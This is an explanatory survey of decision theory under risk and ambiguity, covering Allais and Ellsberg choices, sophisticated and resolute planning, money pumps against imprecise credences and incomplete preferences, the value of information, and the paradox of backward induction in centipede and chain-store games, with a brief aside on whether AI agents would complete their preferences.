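*Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* breaks the consequentialist hypothesis into dynamic consistency, separability and reduction. Reduction means that a person values a plan only as the gamble it amounts to. Hammond's consistency in subtrees is a form of separability. Each type of planner avoids the theorem by violating a different condition. A naive Rhoda violates dynamic consistency because she fails to carry out her plan. A sophisticated Rhoda carries out the plan she adopts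 but violates reduction, because she rejects a plan whose gamble she likes best. A resolute Rhoda violates separability, because she takes the million at a node where, starting afresh, she would gamble.

The theorem implies that a conflict must exist somewhere, but it can be small. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) studied people who choose how much to consume and how to invest the rest. They derived sufficient conditions for a person to stay consistent while having separate attitudes to time and risk and being indifferent to when a risk resolves. Departures of a reasonable size from these conditions produced surprisingly little inconsistency.

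### Machina's reply: risks already borne

The economist Mark Machina rejects separability. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), he holds that a risk someone has already borne still matters to what they should do next. When Rhoda reaches the node, she has just come through an 89% chance of receiving $1 million outright. If she keeps that chance in her calculation, the sure million still scores 1 and the gamble 0.9901, so she takes the million as planned. Had the other branch paid nothing, the scores would be 0.0121 and 0.02, and she would gamble as planned.

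In Machina's example, a mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. Abigail wins the toss, and Benjamin asks for another, since his mother has said she prefers tosses. She refuses because he has had his chance. Most people would side with the mother, and she does seem to be taking into account a risk that is over. But a defender of Hammond could say that a treat won in a fair toss is a different consequence from a treat simply given, in which case she violates none of Hammond's principles. This defence is less natural for Rhoda, since $1 million buys the same things whichever branch it came from.

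Machina's reply has the awkward implication that two people with the same tastes and the same options may have to choose differently because of prizes that neither can now win. It is also hard to say how far back to go in counting past risks. Rhoda has come through many other risks in her life, and Machina's principle gives no obvious reason to leave them out.

Buchak discusses a related practical objection from the philosopher R. A. Briggs. An expected-utility maximiser can replace a branch of a tree with one number, while Rhoda generally cannot. Buchak replies that Rhoda can still evaluate a branch separately if all its outcomes are worse than those elsewhere, or all are better. This condition fails in the first Allais tree, because the million on the other branch falls between the gamble's two prizes.

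### Briggs's charge of dominated strategies

Briggs's main objection concerns a Rhoda who foresees her own choices. Suppose she can either choose now between the certain million and the Allais gamble, or first learn whether she is in the 11% branch, receive a bonus worth 0.005 whatever happens, and choose afterwards. If she waits, she will gamble at the node, so waiting scores 0.9951. She therefore takes the million now, which scores 1. But waiting and then choosing the million would have scored 1.005 and left her better off in every possible case, so Briggs calls her strategy dominated.

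Buchak agrees that choosing a strategy is irrational when an available one dominates it, and that a naive Rhoda is therefore irrational. A resolute Rhoda avoids the problem by accepting the bonus and taking the million. Buchak denies that this better strategy is available to a sophisticated Rhoda, who can't choose "accept the bonus and then take the million" at any single time because she can't make her later choice now. Briggs replies that a strategy can be available to a person even if they can never choose all of it at once.

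According to Buchak, whether to choose sophisticatedly or resolutely depends on what an agent is. If a person is a series of momentary selves, each self can influence later ones only as she might influence other people, and sophisticated choice makes sense. The two Rhodas are then like two players who each respond as well as possible to the other but end up with an outcome that both like less than another. This is unfortunate, but neither has made a mistake. If the agent is instead the whole person over time, she can choose whole strategies and should choose resolutely. Buchak thinks that Briggs needs sophisticated choice from the first picture and availability over time from the second.

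This answer is coherent, but Buchak accepts that a defender of risk-weighted utility cannot endorse sophisticated choice and also hold the whole person responsible for forgoing a sure gain. An expected-utility maximiser can remain neutral about momentary selves, since sophisticated and resolute choice lead to the same actions. Buchak leaves the dispute about agency open, but suggests that resolute choice may be the better option for anyone who thinks a person's selves have a unity that separate people lack.

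*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if someone values the overall shape of a gamble for its own sake, and not only its possible outcomes, making the choices that critics object to does not show that they are irrational.

### Ellsberg's urn and the worst-case chooser

Rhoda knows the odds, but in a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, people know only some of them. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single probability for black explains both preferences, because the first requires it to be below a third and the second requires it to be above.

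Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that allows both. The person holds a set of probabilities, works out the expected utility of each bet under every one of them, and judges the bet by the lowest result. Suppose the person thinks there may be from 15 to 45 black balls, and a winning bet is worth 1. Red then scores 1/3 and black 1/6, while "black or yellow" scores 2/3 and "red or yellow" 1/2.

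Now someone draws a ball and will announce only whether it is yellow. If it is, the chooser wins. If not, the chooser bets on red or on black. Planning to bet on black amounts to betting on "black or yellow". This plan scores 2/3 and the plan to bet on red scores 1/2, so the chooser plans to bet on black.

The announcement is "not yellow", and the chooser updates each probability in the set by Bayes' rule. If the urn has 15 black balls, 45 balls are not yellow and 30 of them are red, so the probabilities are 2/3 for red and 1/3 for black. If it has 45 black balls, 75 are not yellow, and the probabilities are 2/5 for red and 3/5 for black. The lowest probability is 2/5 for red and 1/3 for black, so the chooser switches to red.

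The prize for yellow hedged the bet on black before the announcement, because every ball that isn't red or black is yellow, but it no longer does so afterward.

Machina's reply would let the chooser keep the prize for yellow in the calculation and stay with black. A theorem that Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton proved in 1993, explained by Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, limits this remedy. Suppose a person ranks options at every later node as they would have ranked them in advance, holding fixed what the plan promised elsewhere. Suppose also that their preferences, before and after the news, satisfy all of Leonard Savage's axioms for expected utility except the sure-thing principle. Then the person must bet as if each event had a single probability. Such a person can still make the Allais choices, but not Ellsberg's, so anyone who wants to defend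 Ellsberg's choices must change another of these assumptions.

### Restricting the beliefs

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, keep both dynamic consistency and separability by restricting the set of probabilities. They prove that a worst-case chooser is dynamically consistent exactly when the set is "rectangular" and the chooser updates each probability in it by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular if it contains every combination of a possible probability for the coming news with possible probabilities for what follows it.

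The chooser's set fails this test. It allows the chance of "not yellow" to range from 1/2 to 5/6, and the chance of red given "not yellow" to range from 0.4 to 2/3, but it excludes most combinations of the two. Adding the missing combinations makes the set rectangular, but it also lets the chance of red range from 0.2 to 0.556, as if the urn might hold 18 to 50 red balls, when the chooser knows that it holds 30. "Black or yellow" now scores only 0.444 while "red or yellow" still scores 0.5, so the chooser plans to bet on red and does so.

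With this repair, the chooser therefore loses one of Ellsberg's two preferences, and now ranks a bet with exactly 60 winning balls below one that may have as few as 45. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this and conclude that ambiguity makes dynamic consistency problematic in some settings. They also warn against reading the enlarged set as the urns the chooser thinks possible, because it represents preferences that already include reasoning backward through the tree.

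They think the repair has no drawback in many economic models. For example, suppose a price goes up or down by one each day, and an investor is unsure whether the chance of a rise is 45% or 55%. The investor's beliefs about each next step generate a rectangular set directly. Which set is right also depends on what the chooser will learn. If the announcement were about whether the ball is red, the chooser's original set would already be rectangular.

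The restriction is harder to meet under the smooth ambiguity model, in which people average over the possible probabilities, with a penalty for spread, rather than looking only at the worst. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) found that this model allows dynamic consistency and separability together in fewer situations than one might expect.

*Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* (Hill, 2020) argues that the supposed conflict comes from assigning the chooser the wrong decision tree. An investor in a drug company, for example, may expect to hear whether a trial went badly, to hear full results, or to hear nothing. If she thinks she may hear nothing, her preference beforehand can match her preference after hearing nothing, even if she would choose differently after partial news. Consistency then gives no reason to condemn her. If she does expect exactly the partial report, Hill proves that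 consistency requires her beliefs to be rectangular, which rules out Ellsberg's preferences. This helps when nobody has specified what the chooser expects to learn. But the chooser in the urn problem knows exactly what the announcement will be, so Hill must say that anyone who still plans to bet on black does not see the problem that way.

### Updating to fit the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep Ellsberg's choices and dynamic consistency, and give up separability. Their chooser updates only some of the probabilities in the set, and the plan determines which. Someone who planned to bet on black keeps those under which black is at least as likely as red, which means at least 30 black balls. On learning that the ball is not yellow, they give black at worst a 0.5 chance and red at worst a 0.4 chance, so they stay with black. In the tree where yellow pays nothing, the chooser plans to bet on red,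 keeps the probabilities with at most 30 black balls, and stays with red.

Epstein and Le Breton's theorem does not rule this out because it assumes a stronger requirement. Here, the chosen plan must still be among the best options at the node, but the person's ranking of the other options may change. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that worst-case choosers cannot satisfy several stronger requirements, including one that a strict preference for the plan must not weaken to indifference.

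The updated beliefs must also depend on the menu. Suppose the chooser can take a third option at the node, a sure 0.55. Planning in advance to take it is not optimal in either tree. But to turn it down later, a chooser who planned to bet on black must rule out every urn with fewer than 37 black balls, and one who planned to bet on red must rule out every urn with more than 24 black balls. The same person would therefore draw incompatible conclusions about the same urn from the same announcement.

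Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no updating rule of this kind can keep every worst-case chooser consistent without depending on the menu. They note that such rules can be seen as rationalising earlier choices. This may be acceptable if the set of probabilities only describes preferences, but if it is meant to describe what the person believes about the urn, it is hard to see why a plan to bet on black should be evidence that there are more black balls. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the approach to other models, including the smooth model.

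### Planning around the switch

Siniscalchi keeps both the beliefs and the reversal, and has the chooser plan for the reversal as Strotz's consistent planner would. Suppose the chooser can also take a safe option at the start, which pays 0.5 if the ball is not yellow and 1 if it is. This option scores 0.583. The plan to bet on black scores 0.667, but the chooser knows they would switch to red, and the plan to bet on red scores 0.5, so they take the safe option.

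Siniscalchi defines this kind of planning using one person's initial preferences over whole trees, without a game between selves. Suppose someone prefers a tree that allows only the later bet on black to one that allows only the bet on red, but values a tree that allows both no more than the one with only red. The best explanation is that they expect to choose red if they can. An observer can therefore detect foresight without asking the person what they expect to do.

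The approach works with any way of updating beliefs, but the person gives up the best plan. It can also lead people to refuse free information, which critics cite as an argument against ambiguity aversion.

Epstein and Schneider's chooser would also take the safe option, so this choice alone cannot distinguish them from Siniscalchi's planner. Offering each a device that locks in the later bet on black would. Siniscalchi's planner would pay up to 0.083 for it, the difference between 0.667 and 0.583. Epstein and Schneider's chooser would pay nothing, since the bet on black is worth only 0.444 under the enlarged set of probabilities. Hanany and Klibanoff's chooser would also pay nothing, because they would bet on black anyway.

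## Arguments from loss: imprecise credences, forgone gains and unwanted information

Briggs objected that a sophisticated Rhoda passes up a bonus and so ends up, in every possible case, with less than she could have had. Many arguments against unusual attitudes to risk, belief and value take this form. The person's attitude permits each choice in a series, yet the series leaves them worse off, however things turn out, than another series they could have followed. Critics conclude that the attitude is irrational if the person could have foreseen this.

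How much such a loss proves depends on what the person knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a money pump. Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each swap to a computer he prefers. He starts with computer C and $100, and after three surprise offers he has computer C and $97.

Now suppose Alex knows that three offers are coming, and that refusing one ends the series. He can reason backward. If he held computer A, he would make the last trade and finish with C and $97. So when he holds B and someone offers him A, he is choosing between B with $99 and C with $97, and he keeps B. He makes only the first trade, which he is happy with. The simple pump therefore works only on someone who doesn't know what is coming, though more complex series of offers can exploit a person with Alex's preferences who foresees every step.

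In a fair test, the person knows about every offer in advance and has no unplanned changes of belief or taste. The critic also has to assume something about how the person plans, because a resolute planner can often avoid the loss.

### Elga's two bets

A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to put a number on the chance that the next object will be toothpaste. Many philosophers think such evidence supports only an imprecise credence, a set of probabilities such as all those from 0.1 to 0.8. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no perfectly rational person has imprecise credences.

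Elga imagines someone who cares only about money and values every dollar equally. This person knows that they will get two offers in quick succession, and that their opinion about a claim, H, will not change in between:

- **Bet A:** lose $10 if H is true, win $15 otherwise.
- **Bet B:** win $15 if H is true, lose $10 otherwise.

Anyone who takes both bets gains $5 for certain. If the probability of H is *x*, bet A is worth 15 − 25*x* and bet B is worth 25*x* − 10. A person with a single probability for H refuses A only if *x* is at least 0.6, and refuses B only if *x* is at most 0.4, so they never refuse both.

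With a credence from 0.1 to 0.8, the value of A ranges from −5 to 12.5 and the value of B from −7.5 to 10. A natural rule permits any option that is best under at least one probability in the set. Refusing A is best under 0.8 and refusing B is best under 0.1, so the person may refuse both and pass up the certain $5 from accepting both.

Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person would not do this. He admits he has no further argument for it and asks readers to picture the case. His conclusion still allows two people with the same evidence to have different probabilities, as long as each probability is exact.

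The simplest repair is to act on the midpoint of the range, here 0.45. Someone who does this takes both bets, but must also treat a ticket that pays $100 if H is true as worth exactly $45. If the evidence is too thin to support a probability of exactly 0.45, it is hard to see how it could support a price of exactly $45.

Another repair lets actions change beliefs. Refusing bet A would narrow the person's credence range to 0.6 to 0.8, so they would then take bet B. Elga replies that, by the same reasoning, putting on a poncho would have to make someone unsure about the weather confident of rain. Lennertz, in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, avoids this by leaving the credence unchanged and having the person accept a precise probability for the purpose of acting, as people often act on assumptions they do not fully believe.

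### Judging the whole series

A defender of imprecise credences can also hold that rationality applies to series of choices as well as single ones. Refusing both A and B is then impermissible, even though each refusal is permissible on its own. In a closely related proposal, the person who refuses A plans to take B and then carries out the plan.

Elga objects to both proposals with the case of Sally, who has an imprecise credence and cares only about money. In one situation, she has refused A and is considering B. In another, she is considering B but was never offered A. Taking or refusing B has the same monetary consequences in both, and her beliefs about H are the same, so Elga thinks rationality must require the same of her in both. He compares a bare rule against breaking plans to a rule against breaking mirrors.

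This objection relies on separability, because it assumes that what Sally has already turned down cannot affect what she should do now. Machina's mother, who refuses Benjamin a second coin toss, rejects that assumption, and so does every resolute planner. Elga mentions resolute choice only briefly, so his argument gives people who already accept resolute choice little reason to give up imprecise credences.

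Sophisticated planning offers a defence that does not give up separability. The worst-case chooser from Ellsberg's urn would refuse either bet on its own, because the lowest value of each is below zero. But a worst-case chooser who knows that both are coming can work backward from B:

| | Worst-case value of taking B | Worst-case value of refusing B |
|---|---|---|
| After taking A | 5 | −5 |
| After refusing A | −7.5 | 0 |

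The chooser will take B if they took A and refuse B if they refused A. The first choice is therefore between a certain $5 and nothing, so they take both bets. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) accepted this but noted that the worst-case rule sometimes makes people pay to avoid relevant information.

Chandler proved in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that a worst-case chooser never refuses both bets, whatever the range. The proof assumes that choosers know their own beliefs, will remember what they chose, and are certain that they will choose rationally and that their opinion of H will not change.

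Even with the same foresight, the permissive rule allows Sally to refuse both A and B. Suppose she thinks she is as likely as not to take B, whatever she does about A. Under the probability 0.8, refusing A is worth 5 on average and taking it is worth 0, so she may refuse it. The rule then allows her to refuse B under the probability 0.1.

Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, argues that people with imprecise credences cannot make the predictions that the worst-case defence needs. Offered a dollar ticket on a claim like H for 45 cents, such a person might accept now and refuse five minutes later, on a whim. If they cannot tell what they would do about B, they cannot reason backward from that choice. This is a good objection to the worst-case rule as a description of ordinary people, but it has less force against someone who has adopted the rule, since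 they would reliably refuse the ticket at 45 cents. Mahtani replies that perfectly steady betting removes the reason for thinking that the credence was imprecise. But the toothpaste example gave a different reason, the poor quality of the evidence.

The remaining reply is that refusing both bets is not irrational. Isaac Levi accepted that his theory could permit it, and saw no obligation to use the same probability for two separate decisions. Chandler adds that the person never chooses between "both" and "neither", so the usual ban on choosing a dominated option does not apply. Buchak used the same point to defend a sophisticated Rhoda, but it is less convincing here, because Rhoda wants to gamble when she reaches the node, whereas nothing in Sally's preferences stops her from taking the second bet. The loss is easy to avoid, and a person who suffers it has combined their choices carelessly.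 That counts against using the permissive rule alone, but it is weaker evidence against the imprecise credence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports a further worry that Elga's argument proves too much, because a parallel argument would show that any two goods can be ranked.

### Preferences with gaps

In an example from the encyclopedia's article on dynamic choice, Kay has no preference between a six-day beach holiday with her children and a two-month painting course. If she were indifferent between them, she would prefer a slightly better holiday to the course, but she also has no preference between the course and a seven-day holiday. Her preferences are therefore incomplete.

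Someone like Kay can lose a day of holiday by swapping the seven-day holiday for the course, then the course for the six-day holiday. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up with something worse than she had. The philosopher John Broome gives a similar example about Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. If Abraham cannot rank obeying God against saving Isaac, he may set out for the mountain and may also turn back at its foot. Turning back saves Isaac, but it is worse than never having set out, because the journey has damaged Isaac's trust in him.

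Johan Gustafsson defends money pumps of this kind as an argument for complete preferences. This pump is weaker than the one used against Alex, because Alex's preferences require him to make every trade, while Kay's only permit hers and she could keep the course. Gustafsson's argument therefore needs the further claim that rational preferences should not even permit such a loss.

Kay could also adopt a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the seven-day holiday, she would refuse the six-day one and keep the course. This is much easier than what McClennen asks of the potential addict, who must stop while preferring to go on. Kay has no preference between the course and the six-day holiday, so the policy never requires her to act against one. It violates separability, since someone whose first offer was a choice between the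 course and the six-day holiday could choose either. Elga could therefore object to it as he did to Sally's plan. But the past offer only settles a choice that her preferences leave open, and people often settle such choices by tossing a coin.

Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about whether AI agents would face pressure to complete their preferences. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that an agent with incomplete preferences could often do better by its own standards if it bound itself in advance, and that doing so would tend to complete its preferences. Suppose an agent judges outcomes by two standards, prefers one outcome to another only when it is better on both, and otherwise leaves things as they are. The existing state scores 2 on each standard. If a fair coin lands heads, the agent can switch to an outcome that scores 10 and 0, and if it lands tails, to one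 that scores 0 and 10. The two standards rank the outcomes differently each time, so the agent never switches and scores 2 on both. If it had committed itself to always switching, its expected score would have been 5 on each.

Elliott Thornley argued in the same year that the money pumps do not show that capable agents must have complete preferences, because an agent can follow the policy about options already turned down. Thornley has also proposed training agents to have no preference between shutting down sooner and later, which would be of little use if agents tended to develop the missing preference. The coin example does not settle the dispute. The agent can plan to switch and carry out the plan without ranking the outcomes, since it has no preference against either switch. But an observer who saw only this tree could not tell this agent from one that added the two scores.

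### Good's theorem

A different kind of loss comes from turning down information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected utility never does worse, on average, by looking at free evidence before deciding. Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) reports that Frank Ramsey had reached the result in an unpublished note, and that Hosiasson anticipated Good's argument in 1931.

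The theorem assumes that:

- the person will maximise expected utility by the same utilities before and after looking;
- they will update their probabilities by conditionalising on what they learn, and know that they will;
- exactly one of the possible findings is true, and looking will reveal which;
- looking costs nothing and changes neither the options nor their payoffs;
- looking does not affect the events on which the payoffs depend.

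For example, suppose a friend knows what the next object in the stranger's bag is. The friend tosses a fair coin out of your sight and offers to tell you whether the claims "the coin landed heads" and "the next object is toothpaste" match, meaning that both are true or both are false. You can bet on heads, winning 3 if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong. If your probability for toothpaste is exactly 0.8, learning that the claims match raises your probability for heads to 0.8, and learning that they don't match lowers it to 0.2.

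| | Claims match | Claims do not match | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 2.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Don't bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice after hearing | 2.2 | 0 | 1.1 |

If you decide now, you must choose one row for both columns, and the better row is worth 1. If you listen first, you can take the better entry in each column, which is worth 1.1.

The general proof follows the same steps. For each act *a* and possible finding *e*, let *f*(*a*, *e*) be the probability of *e* multiplied by the expected utility of *a* given *e*. Deciding now is worth the largest total that a single act can achieve, maxₐ Σₑ *f*(*a*, *e*). Deciding after looking is worth Σₑ maxₐ *f*(*a*, *e*). Let *a*\* be the best act to choose now. For every finding *e*, maxₐ *f*(*a*, *e*) is at least *f*(*a*\*, *e*), because *a*\* is one of the available acts. Summing these inequalities over all findings gives the theorem. Looking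 is strictly better if some possible finding would make another act better than *a*\*.

Some apparent exceptions clearly violate an assumption. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad*, mention someone deciding whether to read *Murder on the Orient Express* when a friend offers to name the killer. This information is not free in Good's sense, because learning it would make the book less enjoyable.

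Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* describes a less obvious exception. An unmarked clock has one hand, which points in one of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance tells you the direction only to within one place. For 60 cents you can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the number is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even. Before looking, each ticket is worth 50 cents to you, so you buy neither. If the hand points to 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so you buy the even ticket and lose. If the hand points to an even number, you buy the odd ticket and lose. Looking therefore costs you 60 cents every time. The third assumption fails because the possible findings overlap and you can't tell exactly which one you have received. If you could, you would know that the hand points to the middle number. Ahmed and Salow concede that this account of inexact perception is controversial.

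### Refusing to know the odds

Good's first assumption fails for Rhoda. She would pay a little to take the certain million before learning whether she is in the 11% branch of the Allais tree, because she knows she would gamble if she learned she was in it.

Wakker's *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (1988) argues that anyone who violates independence will prefer to avoid information in some choice. Suppose someone prefers A to B but, when each is mixed with C, prefers the mixture containing B. If they learn whether C has happened before they choose, they will choose A whenever it has not, which gives them the mixture with A. They will therefore pay a little to choose before they learn, because they can then have the mixture with B.

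Schlee's *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory* shows that perfect information never has negative value for someone who satisfies a weak dominance axiom. If Rhoda learned exactly what the gamble would pay, she would take it only when it was going to pay $5 million. She would never end with less than $1 million, and by her own rule this prospect is worth 1.01. The only news she avoids is partial news that leads her to gamble without telling her whether she will win.

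Imprecise credences produce the same aversion through a process called dilation. In the example of the friend with the coin, suppose your credence in toothpaste ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. For any probability *p* in that range, the chance of heads with toothpaste is *p*/2, and the chance of tails without toothpaste is (1 − *p*)/2. These add up to ½, so the probability of heads given a match is *p*/2 divided by ½, which is *p*. Learning that the claims match therefore changes your credence in heads from exactly ½ to the range from 0.1 to 0.8. Learning that they don't match changes it to the range from 0.2 to 0.9. If you had no idea at all about the second claim, your credence in heads would go from ½ to the whole interval from 0 to 1.

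The philosopher Roger White, who devised a puzzle of this kind, finds this unacceptable. A report of a match seems to be no evidence about the coin, and you know beforehand that your credence will spread out whatever you hear, so it is odd to start with exactly ½. The encyclopedia's article on imprecise probabilities replies that the report is evidence about the coin under every value of *p* except ½. The two spread-out states also differ, because the values of *p* that make toothpaste likely make heads likely after a match and unlikely after a mismatch. This makes dilation less mysterious, but it can still leave you worse off.

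Before the friend speaks, the bet on heads is worth exactly 1. Afterwards its worst-case value is −0.6 if the claims match and −0.2 if they do not, so a worst-case chooser will refuse it either way. Such a chooser would therefore pay any amount below 1 to avoid hearing the friend's free report. Bradley and Steele credit Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, among others, with earlier examples of such payments.

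Bradley and Steele prefer a rule that excludes an option only when another beats it under every probability in the set. After hearing the friend, you may then bet or not. Under *p* = 0.8, listening could be worth anywhere from −0.1 to 1.1, depending on which you choose after each finding, while paying a small sum not to listen is worth slightly less than 1. Neither clearly beats the other, so you may do either. Bradley and Steele prove that listening is always permissible under this rule. Whatever act a given probability favours after each finding remains available, so by Good's theorem the most that listening could be worth under that probability is at least the value of deciding now.

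Neither rule avoids every loss. The worst-case chooser collects Elga's $5 but sometimes has to pay to avoid information, while the permissive chooser never has to pay to avoid it but may forgo the $5.

### Ignorance as self-control

Even a person with exact probabilities and a standard attitude to risk can be better off not knowing. Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti showed in 2000 that present bias can have this effect. Suppose someone will have a chance tomorrow to enjoy something worth 4 that will later do harm of either 6 or 12, with equal probability. Let β be ½ and δ be 1, so that tomorrow the person will count the later harm at half its size.

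Without more information, the person will count the expected harm of 9 as 4.5 tomorrow and abstain. They will also abstain if they learn that the harm is 12, but if they learn that it is 6, they will count it as 3 and indulge. Today they give tomorrow's pleasure and the later harm the same weight, so indulging looks like a net loss of 2. The information therefore brings a 50% chance of that loss and no chance of a gain. After discounting by β, they would accept a loss of up to 0.5 today to avoid the information.

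If the possible harms are 2 and 16, the person no longer has a reason to stay ignorant. The average is still 9, so without information they abstain, but learning that the harm is 2 lets them enjoy something that today's self also thinks worthwhile. Ignorance helps only when the news would remove a fear that keeps the person to today's plan. It then works as a commitment device, and is worth exactly as much as one that simply prevented indulgence.

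Buchak argued in 2010 that someone who weighs risks as Rhoda does can also rationally decline free evidence, because evidence can mislead. If Rhoda would gamble on learning that she is in the 11% branch, listening gives her a 1% chance overall of ending with nothing when she could have had $1 million, and a 10% chance of $5 million. Her average utility rises from 1 to 1.09. An expected-utility maximiser would accept that exchange, but Rhoda gives the chance of ending worse off more weight than its probability. If that attitude to risk is reasonable, so is her refusal to listen, and Wakker's result gives no independent reason to think otherwise.

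Yet hearing the news can harm Rhoda only through what she does afterwards. If she could hear it and still take the million, it would do her no harm. The same is true of the worst-case chooser with the coin and the present-biased person with the tempting pleasure. Each pays to stay ignorant because they expect to act on the news in a way they now oppose. Buchak's defence therefore justifies ignorance only for someone who cannot trust themselves to keep to a plan.

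## Backward induction: its justification, its paradox and the experiments

A sophisticated planner has to predict choices at nodes the planner will never reach. The sophisticated addict, for example, refuses the drug because of what would happen at the craving node, and so never reaches that node. Such a prediction seems harmless when it rests on known facts about a drug, but it leads to a paradox when it rests on someone being rational. Game theorists found this paradox in two-person games.

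### Two games solved from the end

Robert Rosenthal introduced the centipede game in 1981. *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (Engineering & Science, 1994) describes a four-turn version played by Rita and Bruce. Two pots start with 40 cents and 10 cents. Rita moves first, and they alternate turns. On each turn, the player can take the larger pot, which ends the game and leaves the other player the smaller one, or pass, which doubles both pots.

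| How the game ends | Rita gets | Bruce gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rita takes on turn 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Bruce takes on turn 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Rita takes on turn 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Bruce takes on turn 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

On turn 4 Bruce gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so he takes. On turn 3 Rita therefore expects 80 cents if she passes, so she takes $1.60. On turn 2 Bruce expects 40 cents if he passes, so he takes 80 cents. On turn 1 Rita therefore expects 20 cents if she passes, so she takes 40 cents. If each of them had passed once, both would have ended with four times as much.

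Reinhard Selten's chain-store game of 1978 has the same structure. A chain has a shop in each of 20 towns, and a local rival in each town decides in turn whether to open a competing shop. The chain earns 5 in a town where the rival stays out, 2 if it shares the market with the rival and 0 if it starts a price war. A rival gets 1 by staying out, 2 by sharing and 0 in a price war. In the last town there are no later rivals to deter, so the chain shares and the rival enters. A price war in the nineteenth town would therefore deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. The chain shares in all 20 towns and earns 40. If it fought the first three rivals and this deterred the other seventeen, it would earn 85. Selten accepted the logic of the backward argument but said that in the chain's place he would fight.

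### The paradox of unreached nodes

Rita takes the 40 cents because of what she predicts Bruce would do on turn 2, and her prediction assumes that he is rational and believes she is too. But if the argument is sound, a rational Rita never passes. Bruce reaches turn 2 only if she has passed, which would give him a reason to drop his belief that she is rational.

Bruce would not need much doubt about Rita's rationality. If he passes and Rita takes, he loses 40 cents compared with taking at once, and if she passes again he can gain $2.40. Passing is therefore better for him if he thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance that she will pass again. If her first pass would raise his doubts that far, Rita should pass. But if rational players pass for this reason, her pass gives Bruce no reason to doubt her rationality.

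Ken Binmore argued in 1987 that we need to know why a player made an irrational move before we can say what a rational player would do next. Selten had earlier offered an explanation, treating such moves as independent slips of the hand. If Rita's pass was a slip, Bruce learns nothing from it about turn 3. This is plausible for a single pass, but hard to believe of someone who has passed fifty times in a hundred-move game.

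*Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2009) summarises Philip Reny's argument that the players may begin with a common belief that both maximise expected utility, but that this belief cannot survive a first pass. Play after that need not match the backward induction solution, so passing can be rational.

Cristina Bicchieri showed that the solution needs only limited knowledge and that more knowledge can lead to a contradiction. To take on turn 2, Bruce must know that Rita is rational and that she knows he is. To take on turn 1, Rita must know all this about Bruce. As long as Bruce doesn't know that she knows it, he can explain a pass by supposing that she misjudged him, and still expect her to take on turn 3. If he does know it, her pass contradicts what he knows.

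Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden made a similar point in 1989 about the prisoner's dilemma repeated for a fixed number of rounds. In each round, a player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Backward induction implies that they should defect in every round. Pettit and Sugden replied that either player could break the common belief in rationality by cooperating, so players who hold that belief at the start need not accept the backward argument. They did not conclude that rational players must cooperate.

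### Aumann's theorem and Stalnaker's objection

Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward induction outcome. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) sets out a model in which each player knows their own full plan and the game has no ties that matter. Aumann's rational player never keeps a plan they know would do worse than another from some node onward, even if play will not reach that node.

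Robert Stalnaker denied that common knowledge of rationality has this consequence. Joseph Halpern compared the two positions in 2001 using a short game. Ann can stop at once, which gives her and Bob 2 each. If she goes on, Bob can stop, which gives them 1 each. If he goes on, Ann can stop for 0 each or finish for 3 each. Under backward induction both go on and get 3 each.

Suppose, however, that Bob would stop if he had the chance, and Ann knows it. Her best choice is then to stop at once. Bob knows that she will stop, and that she would finish the game if she ever had a last turn. But if she went on instead, he would learn that he had been wrong about her, and might conclude that she would also make the mistake of stopping at the end. Given that belief, he should stop. Each choice in their plans is then best given the beliefs the player would hold when making it, all of this is common knowledge,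 and they get 2 each.

Halpern showed that both results are correct and that the difference lies in the meaning of "if Bob were to move". Aumann assumes that Bob's opinion about Ann's last turn stays the same whatever she does earlier, while Stalnaker lets her first move change it. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* spells out a related assumption, that each player believes the others would still be rational even if she herself switched strategies. Such assumptions are reasonable if a surprising move is a slip, but much less so if it is evidence of what the other player is like, and Bob cannot tell which it is from rationality alone.

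A player may also read a past departure as purposeful, which is called forward induction. Rita gave up a sure 40 cents, and would get only 20 if Bruce took on turn 2. If she passed on purpose, she must think he might pass too, and any chance above one in seven makes passing worthwhile. Bruce still doesn't know what she plans to do next. If she means to take the $1.60 on turn 3, he should take now, but if she hopes they will both keep passing to build up the pots, he should pass and take on turn 4.

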